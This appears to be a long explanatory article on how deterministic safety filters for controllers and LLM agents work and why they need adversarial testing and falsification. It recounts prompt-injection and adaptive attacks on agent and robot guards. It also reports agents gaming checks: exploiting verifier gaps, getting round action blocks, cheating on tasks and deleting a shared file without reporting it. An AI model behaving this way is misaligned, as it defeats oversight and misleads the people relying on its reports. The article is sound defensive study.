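# Stress-testing deterministic safety filters against optimizing proposal generators

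## What a deterministic safety filter is and what it guarantees

A deterministic safety filter is fixed program code that checks each action a decision-maker proposes before it takes effect, and accepts, blocks, or replaces it. The decision-maker may be a human pilot, a neural network flying a drone, or an AI agent with access to somebody's email and bank account. Engineers install the filter because they do not fully trust the decision-maker, often because it is too complicated to verify, whereas the filter is small enough that they can hope to prove things about it. Aerospace engineers have developed such filters over several decades and call the approach run time assurance. Since 2025, research groups have also been placing them in front of agents that run on large language models (LLMs).

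Stress-testing a filter means searching for harmful actions that it accepts. Where to search depends on what the filter guarantees, and that guarantee has many conditions.

### One turn of the loop

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between one and two litres flow in each second, and between zero and one litre flows out. After the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning program operates the valve and tries to keep the heating bill low.

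Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the valve is shut, and the program's next command is to open it. The filter checks the level and the valve's position, applies its rule that the valve may not open above 93 litres, and sends "stay shut" to the valve instead. Some water drains out, the sensor reports a new level, and the cycle begins again. The threshold is 93 because the filter treats 99 litres as its limit and, under the three-second rule, opening the valve commits the tank to as much as six more litres.

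The proposer is whatever generates the actions that the filter judges, which here is the learning program. The state is the set of facts about the world that the filter has on record when it judges an action. For the tank, these are the water level, the valve's position and the number of seconds since the valve last moved. The filter reads the water level from a sensor, so the recorded level can be wrong. A trace is the record over time of states, proposals, verdicts and executed actions. A specification is an exact statement of what every trace must satisfy. For the tank, the level must always be above 0 and below 100, and the valve must follow the three-second rule.

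Most filters enforce a safety specification in the technical sense. Any run of the system that violates such a specification has done so by some definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. "The tank never overflows" is one example. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with the rule that a drone should eventually reach its destination. No finite flight record can show that the drone will never arrive, so a filter has no obvious moment to step in.

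In symbols, write *s* for the state, *p* for the proposal and *a* for the action that the system executes. One turn of the loop is then

*a* = F(*s*, *p*), followed by *s*′ = W(*s*, *a*),

where F is the filter and W is the world. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define the filter in just this way, as a mapping from a state and a desired input to an actual input, and give it two aims in order of priority. It must keep the system within its safety constraints, and it should keep *a* as close to *p* as those constraints permit.

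If a filter didn't have to stay close to the proposal, the problem would often be trivial, since a filter that kept the valve, the aircraft or the bank account locked would pass most safety tests. A bad filter produces false blocks, which are rejections of safe and useful actions. During the development of the ground-collision system described below, one pilot remarked that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

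### Four families of filter

The Simplex architecture consists of a monitor, a switch and a trusted backup controller. When the monitor detects an approaching violation, the switch hands control from the proposer to the backup. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with a case from May 2016, in which the untrusted proposer was a human pilot. A student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That roll and pull is the system's only manoeuvre on the F-16. Much of its appeal is that engineers could verify it in advance and pilots recognise it from their training. *Assuring Learning-Enabled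 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes Simplex as the run-time layer for vehicles and robots that incorporate large AI models.

A gentler alternative to switching changes the command as little as possible. At every instant, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action *a* that minimises ‖*a* − *p*‖², the squared distance from the proposal *p*, while satisfying a set of inequalities called barrier constraints. These constraints are linear in the action, and the filter recomputes them from the current state so that the system stays where recovery is still possible. For example, suppose a spacecraft is drifting towards an obstacle, its thrust can range from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full ahead), and the constraint currently caps thrust at 0.2. The filter passes on a command of 0.1 unchanged. If the command is 1,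 the filter executes 0.2, whereas a Simplex filter with full reverse as its backup would execute −1. Control is smoother than with switching, but the filter needs more computation and a mathematical model whose derivatives it can use.

Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer writes the specification in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "at the next step", and supplies a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm then works out the filter's rule by treating the situation as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model permits. The shield allows an action only if the learner can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whatever the environment does. For the water tank, this game has 602 states, and solving it produces the limit of 93 litres,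 so nobody has to specify that limit by hand. A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe action after it chooses.

For settings where no action is free of risk, Koenighofer and colleagues describe shields that permit an action if the lowest achievable probability of disaster, over a fixed number of further steps, stays under a threshold. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind, calculating risk over the next 20 steps. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building and earned a lower reward. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings at a slightly larger distance from the walls, and it learned faster than a drone with no shield. Such a shield still gives repeatable verdicts, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk over a whole flight stays under the threshold. The threshold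 applies to each step separately, so a proposer that takes the permitted risk every time can exceed it over the flight, as the article acknowledges. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TEMPEST as the only available tool that computes these shields for probabilistic environments.

The newest kind of filter guards LLM agents, which affect the outside world through tool calls. A tool call names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and body for an email-sending tool. Although the agent reasons in free text, its tool calls have a fixed format that ordinary code can check. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is any transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's verified family, and the enforcement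 is to pause and ask the user.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses lists of rules that allow or forbid particular tools with particular arguments. It checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. In the paper's running example, an agent has to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the agent tries to follow it. The policy in force at that point allows only reading emails and posting to that Slack account, so the filter rejects the call to send email and returns an error message. The agent then finishes its original task.

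### What a filter is not

A learned classifier can fill the same role in the loop. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, built one for comparison with their own filter by giving an LLM the same information and asking it to judge compliance. Such a judge may handle cases that no rule-writer thought of, but nobody can write down the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks. Repeatability alone does not distinguish it from a rule-based filter, since a classifier with frozen weights and no random sampling also gives the same answer twice. But explicit rules can be reasoned about exhaustively, which nobody can do with the judgement of a large neural network. In Progent, for example, a solver can compare two policies over every possible tool call and determine whether the new one permits anything that the old one did not.

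A developer can also train the proposer to avoid unsafe actions, by penalising them in the reward or adding a separate cost for them. The proposer will then usually choose fewer unsafe actions, but neither method guarantees that it chooses none. A filter doesn't correct what the proposer tends to propose, and may leave it proposing more unsafe actions than it would have after such training. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a learner that proposes an unsafe action, which the shield replaces, and then receives the reward for the replacement. Nothing in that reward discourages unsafe proposals, so they may well remain in the learner's final policy, which does no harm as long as the shield stays on.

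After-the-fact monitoring examines the trace and reports what it finds. A monitor can have better information than a filter because it has access to the outcomes of actions, but it cannot recall an email that has already been sent. AgentSpec hooks into an agent before an action, after the resulting observation and at the end of the task, but only the check before the action can prevent it.

### Repeatable, not correct

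A deterministic safety filter always gives the same verdict on the same proposal in the same recorded state. This doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right, since a filter that approved every payment to an account number ending in 7 would also be deterministic.

Real rule sets have subtler gaps. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, which they considered the best model available in early 2025, to write AgentSpec rules for household robots. The rules caught 70.96% of hazardous actions, and 95.56% of the actions they flagged were hazardous. Because the rules are fixed, a harmful action that gets through once will get through whenever the same state recurs. A proposer that searches for gaps can exploit this, and an auditor can use it to replay the failure exactly.

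Often only part of the mechanism is deterministic. When an AgentSpec rule matches, it can stop the agent or execute a preset action, and those responses are fixed. It can also consult the user, or tell the LLM to examine and correct its own plan. In those cases the code determines only that the user or the LLM must decide, and the user may be tired or the LLM confused.

VeriGuard's proof covers its policy code but not the inputs to that code. Before deployment, a program verifier proves that the code meets a contract: if certain conditions hold when the code starts, certain others hold when it finishes. At run time, an LLM extracts the code's arguments, such as the role of the person making a request, from the agent's data. If the LLM enters "doctor" for a billing clerk, the verified code will run correctly but apply the doctors' rule to the clerk. The rules themselves can also be wrong or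 incomplete. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), *Progent*'s guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and writing policies by hand is error-prone.

### The guarantee is a conditional

In Progent, an LLM drafts the policy from the user's request and revises it during the task. Code automatically applies any revision that permits no new calls and requires approval for all others. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, a property they call monotonic confinement. They also measured Progent's effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attacks use planted instructions to hijack an agent, and found that the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

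The measurement has little to do with the theorem because, for the benchmark, the researchers set the system to approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user. With every expansion approved, monotonic confinement restricts nothing, so the 1.0% reflects how well the LLM wrote the policies. It is a good result, but it is evidence only about the attacks and tasks tested. The theorem covers all attacks but does not establish whether the permitted calls are harmless.

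A guarantee that did cover harm would have to run roughly as follows. Whatever the proposer is and whatever it is trying to do, the harm in question will not occur, provided that:

1. the specification captures the harm, so that every harmful trace breaks it;
2. the state reading is true at the moment of the check;
3. the model of the world is right, so that actions have the effects that the rule assumes;
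4. a safe fallback exists wherever the filter may have to refuse a proposal;
5. every action passes through the filter.

The list assumes that the code correctly implements its rule, which is the part formal proof handles best. If the state reading is accurate, the model is correct, a fallback is available and coverage is complete, then every trace satisfies the specification. This guarantee protects against the harm people care about only if the specification matches that harm. Each of these premises is a place to search for failure.

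Filters are attractive because their guarantee holds whatever the proposer is. Hobbs and colleagues state that an assured mechanism keeps the whole system safe for all time regardless of the controller it supervises. In the same article, they warn that run time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in that controller. These statements are consistent because the theorem holds for any controller if its premises are true, but the premises may not be true, so the warning is prudent.

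Even careful specifications don't cover every harm. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope any attack that stays within the privileges the task requires. Their example is a seller who tricks a shopping agent into favouring his product over other valid options. The purchase is a permitted call, so the filter does not block it, and the customer is worse off.

The state reading is only as accurate as the component that produces it. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can ensure that the system never enters a state labeled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Zheng and colleagues observe the same problem in newer AI designs, where neural perception feeds a symbolic description of the scene, and sensor noise and misclassifications carry over into that description.

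The water-tank shield guarantees safety only while its model of the world is true. In the game that defines the shield, the controller wins outright if the environment ever does something the model ruled out. This is a reasonable convention, since no controller can guarantee safety in a world that nobody described to it. Tool-call filters also depend on a model of the world. They inspect names and arguments and predict nothing, but their rules rest on the rule writer's belief that each allowed tool does what its description says.

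Whether a safe fallback exists depends partly on timing. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken any rule, but it has no safe action left. Koenighofer and colleagues note that no shield is possible where no safe action exists, and that the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirements, if that is an option. Progent usually falls back on returning an error message and inviting a different action, which is safe only if doing nothing is safe.

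Designers deliberately leave gaps in a filter's coverage. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing, during aerial refuelling or when one of its supporting subsystems has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. These exceptions won the pilots' trust, but they leave parts of the flight without a filter. Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't catch false or manipulative sentences in the agent's reply to the user.

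Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single filter can secure all of this for an LLM agent. A filter can check a plan against the user's intentions before it observes anything, but it can check the surroundings only after sensing them, and the physical motion only while it is under way. They therefore call for three layers, each of which meets its guarantee with a known probability. The chance that at least one layer fails is then at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, by the union bound.

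By the same arithmetic, if each of the five premises holds in 99% of situations, all five hold together in at least 95%. But that figure is an average over the situations that arise, and the proposer's actions help determine which ones do. A proposer that searches for situations where a premise fails can steer towards them repeatedly.

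## Why cooperative proposals leave a filter mostly untested

The easiest way to test a safety filter is to run it with the agent it will supervise and count what goes wrong. If that agent is a cooperative proposer, meaning one that tries to do its task within the rules, the count will probably be low whether the filter is good or bad. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A proposal exercises a filter only if it lies near or beyond the filter's boundary, which separates the actions that the filter accepts from those it rejects.
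2. Cooperative proposals cluster well inside that boundary.
3. A filter can have gaps in places where cooperative proposals never go.
4. After deployment, the proposer may go there.

If all four premises are true, a clean record with a cooperative proposer is little evidence of how the filter will perform in use. The last premise is the most open to doubt because it is a claim about how AI agents behave.

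### What exercises a filter

The filter for the hot-water tank should block any proposal to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Suppose a programmer types 96 by mistake. The faulty filter and the correct one behave differently only if the learning program proposes opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres but no more than 96. A program that keeps the tank between 40 and 70 litres never does this, so it could run for years without revealing the mistake. Even if the valve opens at 95 litres, the tank will usually stay below 100 litres, because reaching 100 requires a gain of at least five of the six litres that the threshold allows for.

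So a proposal tests for missed violations only if a faulty filter would treat it differently from a correct one. Such proposals lie close to the limit when the fault is a wrong numerical limit, but they may lie anywhere when the fault is a missing rule. For example, the filter that approved every account number ending in 7 makes errors far from its own boundary. The first premise is therefore true only if "boundary" means the line between harmful and harmless actions, which the filter's own boundary should match.

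Cooperative proposals do test well for false blocks. The argument concerns only the violations that a filter misses.

The third premise is hard to deny, since code can be wrong about any input that nobody has tried, but it matters more for some filters than for others. If a rule is a single limit and someone has read the code, a few tests on either side of the limit will settle whether the code applies it. The premise matters more if developers have adjusted a filter until it makes no mistakes on a particular log. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report a parallel case in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They asked AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, for a program that lays rectangular tiles on an *n* × *n* grid, using as few tiles as a certain puzzle permits. The program had to work for every *n*, but they scored it only when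 *n* was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares and erratic for other numbers.

### Ten thousand proposals and forty rejections

Take an invented example. An office assistant agent works behind a filter with five rules. The filter blocks:

- any payment above $500;
- any payment that brings the day's total above $2,000;
- any email to an address outside the company directory, unless the user has approved it;
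- any deletion outside the project folder;
- any download from a site that is not on an approved list.

In a month-long trial, the agent makes 10,000 proposals. The filter rejects 40, all under the email rule, and nobody reports any harm. How thoroughly has the trial tested the filter?

The crudest measure is the intervention rate, the share of proposals that the filter blocks or replaces, which here is 0.4%. A low rate could mean that the agent behaves well or that the filter is lax. The number of rejections can also overstate how much of the filter was tested. If the agent tried the same outdated address 35 times, the 40 rejections involve at most six different addresses.

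The number of rules that have triggered, one out of five, is more informative. The log would be the same if any combination of the other four were deleted. The trial is therefore consistent with 16 different filters, and the most permissive of them only blocks emails to strangers.

Software engineers have finer measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers have long judged whether tests are adequate by how many of a program's statements, branches and paths the tests run. A branch is one outcome of a decision in the code, so five rules that can each fire or not fire make ten branches. The trial covered six of them. This 60% branch coverage sounds better than one rule in five, although both figures describe the same log.

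Condition coverage is stricter because it requires every elementary test within a decision to come out both true and false. The email rule tests whether the address is outside the directory and whether the user has withheld approval. If the user never approved an outside address during the trial, both branches of the rule have run but the second test has never come out false, so a bug that let one approval cover every later email would have gone unnoticed.

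Distance to the boundary measures how close the accepted proposals came to rejection. If the largest payment in the trial was $120, the log would look the same whether the limit was the intended $500 or $50,000. Addresses and file names have no such natural distance. One could count how many arguments of a tool call would have to change to reverse the verdict, but changing the recipient is enough to make almost any permitted email forbidden, so nearly every permitted email would be at distance one.

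The daily total needs its own measure because whether that rule fires depends on the agent's earlier actions. With single payments capped at $500, the agent must attempt at least five in a day to exceed $2,000. If it never made more than two, its daily total never passed $1,000, half the limit. Testers can record which sequences of states or actions have occurred, but the number of possible sequences grows very fast with their length. An agent with 12 tools can call them in 144 ordered pairs and 1,728 ordered triples, not counting differences in their arguments.

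Even high coverage would not prove that a filter is good. In their survey of 89 papers on testing neural networks, Guo and colleagues list the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. For filters, coverage also can't reveal a missing rule, because a missing rule has no branches to cover. If nobody thought to write a rule about sharing files by public link, a test suite could cover every branch and condition of the five existing rules without detecting the gap.

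### A robot with and without its guard

The second premise is that cooperative proposals stay well inside the boundary. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually direct evidence for this, because it reports how often a robot's planner produced unsafe plans with no guard. The planner was GPT-4o, a language model, which turned a user's request into a sequence of commands such as "go to region 2". The paper's guard, RoboGuard, checks each plan before the robot carries it out.

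RoboGuard works in two stages. Before deployment, a designer gives it a description of the robot and a few safety rules in ordinary language. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot operates, a second language model reads these rules along with a map of the places and objects the robot has found so far. This model never receives the user's messages, so a malicious user cannot use them to manipulate it. It reasons step by step about what each rule implies in these surroundings and writes the results as temporal logic formulas, such as one forbidding the robot to enter a particular region. The guard joins the formulas with "and" into a single specification.

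The second stage is ordinary code that converts the specification into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the proposed plan one action at a time. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the plan goes through unchanged. Otherwise the guard substitutes a plan derived from the safety specification. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the specification, whatever the planner proposed. A language model writes that specification, so only the enforcement is deterministic.

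The team tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They phrased each in ten ways and tried every phrasing in three types of simulated environment, which makes 210 trials for each method of attack. In some attacks they asked for the behaviour directly, and in others they used adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past a model's own refusals. For the adaptive attacks, an automated attacker refined its prompts against the guarded robot itself, with increasing access to the guard's internals.

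| How the request reached the planner | Unsafe without guard | Unsafe with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial prompts, weaker method | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial prompts, stronger method | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive, sees the guard's inputs and outputs | not applicable | 2.5% |
| Adaptive, also sees the robot's map | not applicable | 2.9% |
| Adaptive, also sees the guard's specification | not applicable | 3.8% |
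| Adaptive, sees both map and guard internals | not applicable | 5.2% |

Without RoboGuard, the planner refused 98.75% of the direct requests. At that rate, 210 direct requests would present the guard with about three unsafe plans, compared with about 194 under the stronger adversarial method. Although the users openly asked for harmful behaviour, the planner was cooperative, so the guard had almost nothing to block. On a physical robot, the planner carried out none of 35 direct requests for harmful behaviour, with or without the guard, so RoboGuard's perfect score on them doesn't show that it works. The adversarial prompts do provide evidence that it works, because the same robot complied with all of them without the guard and none with it.

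RoboGuard also let through all the safe tasks, so its low rates did not come from blocking everything. Against adaptive attackers who could see everything, the rate rose to 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% in the non-adaptive test. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the increase with greater access as marginal, and 5.2% is a good result against such attackers. But each adaptive attack used only 15 queries to a language model, so a longer search might well find more attacks that succeed.

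The remaining failures were specification gaps, in which a filter correctly enforces a rule that is wrong or incomplete, and harm results. Here, the language model had left out a formula or written a bad one for the automaton to enforce. In some trials, the model needed to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the team stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Making its output more random as well raised the rate to 25.7%. The enforcement code was the same throughout. A tester who sent only direct requests would have had very few chances to find these gaps.

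### Proposers that exploit fixed checks

An outsider can push a proposer towards a filter's gaps, as the adversarial prompts did. A proposer may also move towards them without an attacker if it is searching for whatever the filter accepts. AlphaEvolve runs this kind of search. It keeps a population of programs and has a language model rewrite the better ones. A fixed, deterministic evaluator runs each new program and scores it. High-scoring programs stay in the population, and the cycle repeats.

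Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the 67 problems he and his co-authors tried AlphaEvolve on, calls the system "extremely good" at finding exploits in their verification code. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers handle distances only to limited precision, so the first version of the checker accepted distances that were equal within a tiny error. AlphaEvolve quickly put many of the corners in almost the same place. Their distances from any other corner were then equal within the allowed error, so the checker accepted a polygon that did not solve the problem.

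The mathematicians repaired the score by dividing each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If the polygon is one unit across and its shortest side is a thousandth of a unit, this multiplies the error by a million, so crowding the corners together no longer improves the score. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at equal distance from it, but none with four, so the earlier success had come entirely from the gap in the checker.

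Another problem is to find the largest sofa that can get round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions, and a checker that looked only at those positions could have missed the sofa cutting through a wall between one position and the next. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry, also warns that perfect scores can come from a weak test suite or a scoring defect.

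AlphaEvolve can exploit a gap in the scoring code without any intent to deceive, because doing so is one way to raise its score. The comparison with a safety filter is imperfect, since a score measures progress, whereas a filter may return only a rejection. AlphaEvolve also gets thousands of attempts. An agent in an office gets fewer, but many filters let it try again after a rejection, and some explain what was wrong.

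There is evidence that agents use these second chances. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and agents tried to get round the block with other commands. This case is small, but it is the closest to a safety filter because the obstacle was a rule about actions, not a score. The overview also cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks.

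How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete such a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one of the article's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A filter that permitted deletions in that store would have accepted the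 action.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated without being prompted to. AISI used a language model to detect the cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids that uncertainty by planting known gaps in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent has used one.

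An agent that behaves well in a trial may also behave differently once its circumstances change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade the trick needed to pass it. Among agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, 33% did so in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, and Vaid traced the difference to one added sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

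The model's weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout. A trial with lone agents would have been badly misleading about how the same model behaves in a team. The result does not hold for every model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

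Agents in these experiments treated whatever the check accepted as permitted. A deterministic filter makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input, so if one agent found a bad proposal that the filter accepts, the whole team could start using it. The check also rejected correct work, and in one experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised the cheating rate from 0% to 14%. A filter that blocks safe proposals may have a similar effect, because it gives even a well-meaning agent a reason to look for something else that the filter will accept.

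### If use stays cooperative

For some filters, a test should imitate expected use. A gap that nobody ever enters does no harm, and searching for it takes time away from failures that will happen. Pilots do not search for ways to hit the ground that Auto GCAS will permit, so years of ordinary flying are good evidence about that system. A trial with no failures can also put a statistical upper bound on the failure rate for proposals that arise in the same way.

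The trial cannot establish that AI agents will stay cooperative in use, as Vaid's experiments show, and people install filters largely because they doubt it. A developer with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra has better grounds for confidence than one with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but if even the 0.8% rate carried over to real work, an agent that ran 10,000 tasks would cheat in about 80 of them. Testing on expected use is still the right way to measure false blocks, but a filter also needs a test in which the proposer tries to get unsafe proposals past it.

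The other objection is that cooperative agents often cross the boundary by mistake. The premise is sound. Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported publicly, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, classifies 43.4% of them as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking, or gaming a check. A language model sorted the reports and nobody has verified them, but the gap is wide. Another 17.2% involved destructive actions, which a filter should catch. An agent that proposes forbidden actions by mistake every day tests its filter regularly.

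A cooperative agent's mistakes mainly test whether the filter rejects violations that somebody foresaw. A rejection shows the developer that a rule works, but when a mistake falls into a gap in the rules, the filter records an ordinary acceptance, and the gap is discovered only if someone notices the damage and traces it back. Mistakes also aren't directed at gaps. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its proposals and one error in a thousand lands in a gap. In 10,000 proposals it will make about 100 errors, with roughly a 10% chance that at least one lands in a gap.

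The forty rejections in the office trial are of this kind and show that the filter can detect an address outside the directory. If the agent also emailed the company's salary list to a colleague who should not have it, that email is among the 9,960 acceptances, and nobody reading the log has a reason to open it.

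## How falsification turns a safety rule into a search problem

Falsification is a search for an input that makes a system break a stated requirement. Engineers developed it for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control machinery such as cars, aircraft and pacemakers. They give a search program a simulator of the system and an exact requirement. The program tries an input, measures how close the simulated run came to breaking the requirement, and uses that measurement to choose its next input. These measurements guide the search towards gaps in a safety filter that a cooperative agent's mistakes would reach only by chance.

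### Rules with time limits

The requirement must be exact enough for a program to score. Engineers usually write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for quantities that vary over time, such as a car's speed or an account's balance. The smallest unit of STL is an atom, an inequality about a single moment, such as "speed ≤ 120". "Not", "and" and "or" combine atoms, and two operators extend them over time:

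- G[a,b] φ, read "always φ", means that φ holds at every moment from *a* to *b* seconds from now.
- F[a,b] φ, read "eventually φ", means that φ holds at one or more moments in that interval.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example of each:

F[0,100] (distance to goal < 10)

G[0,∞) not (horizontal separation < 500 and vertical separation < 100)

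The first requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. The second forbids two aircraft from ever being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

Because the first formula has a time limit, a single simulated run of 100 seconds can violate it. No finite record could do so without the limit, just as none can violate the requirement that the drone eventually arrive.

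### From true or false to a number

An STL formula is either true or false of a given trace. Robustness, written ρ, replaces that verdict with a number that measures the margin. Five rules are enough to compute it for the formulas above, where *t* is the moment at which the formula applies:

| Formula | Robustness at time *t* |
|---|---|
| atom, *h* ≥ 0 | the value of *h* at time *t* |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
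| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |

"And" takes the smaller number because both parts must hold, so the weaker one sets the margin. "Always" does the same across every moment in its interval. "Eventually" needs only one good moment and takes the best. "Or" takes the larger of its two parts, which follows from the rules for "not" and "and". (In continuous time, the exact definitions use the infimum and supremum, since a smallest or largest value may not exist.)

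Suppose the rule is "not (horizontal separation < 500 feet and vertical separation < 100 feet)", and two aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically. The horizontal atom has robustness 500 − 800 = −300, and the vertical atom has robustness 100 − 60 = 40. "And" takes the smaller value, −300, and "not" flips its sign, so the aircraft are 300 feet from a violation. At 450 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically, the atoms have robustness 50 and 10, "and" gives 10, and "not" gives −10, so the aircraft have broken the rule by 10 feet.

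Positive robustness implies that the trace satisfies the formula, and negative robustness implies that it violates it. At exactly zero, it could do either. To find a violation, it is therefore enough to push the robustness below zero:

minimise ρ(φ, M(*u*)) over all permitted inputs *u*,

where M is the simulator and M(*u*) is the trace it produces.

The search needs a score that shows how close each run came to breaking the rule, because a true-or-false verdict can't guide it. If a car must stay below 120, runs that peak at 60 and 119 both pass, but their robustness values are 60 and 1, so the second is a far more promising place to look for a violation. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes the standard loop: propose an input, simulate it, compute the robustness, and choose the next input using all the earlier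 scores. The loop ends when the robustness goes negative or the simulation budget runs out. It doesn't require access to the simulator's internals, and it doesn't have to find the lowest possible robustness, since any input with a negative value is a counterexample.

### A car that must not exceed 120

Falsification researchers often test their tools on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses it to explain the method. The car starts at rest and the simulation lasts 50 seconds. The requirement, G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120), is that the speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds. Its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period.

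An input specifies the throttle and brake settings at every instant, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. The search therefore describes each input with ten numbers. Seven give the throttle, from 0 to 100, at evenly spaced times, and three give the brake, from 0 to 325. A smooth curve joins each set of points.

Suppose the search proposes full throttle at the first three points, none at the other four, and no braking. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the robustness is about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the rule no longer applies. With full throttle at all seven points, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the ten numbers that define this input are a counterexample. The fourth throttle point lies outside the window, at 25 seconds, but it affects the result because the throttle curve in the first run starts falling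 towards it at about 17 seconds.

The margin is so thin that random sampling never broke the limit in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each, so undirected testing is nearly useless here. But once a counterexample is found, anyone with the simulator can check it. In the field's annual competition, entrants submit the inputs they found, and a validator confirms that they violate the requirement (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

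### The critical time

Robustness reduces a whole trace to one number, so it doesn't show when the margin was smallest. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues recover this information with the critical time, the moment that determines the robustness value. In both runs of the car, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed within the window is highest.

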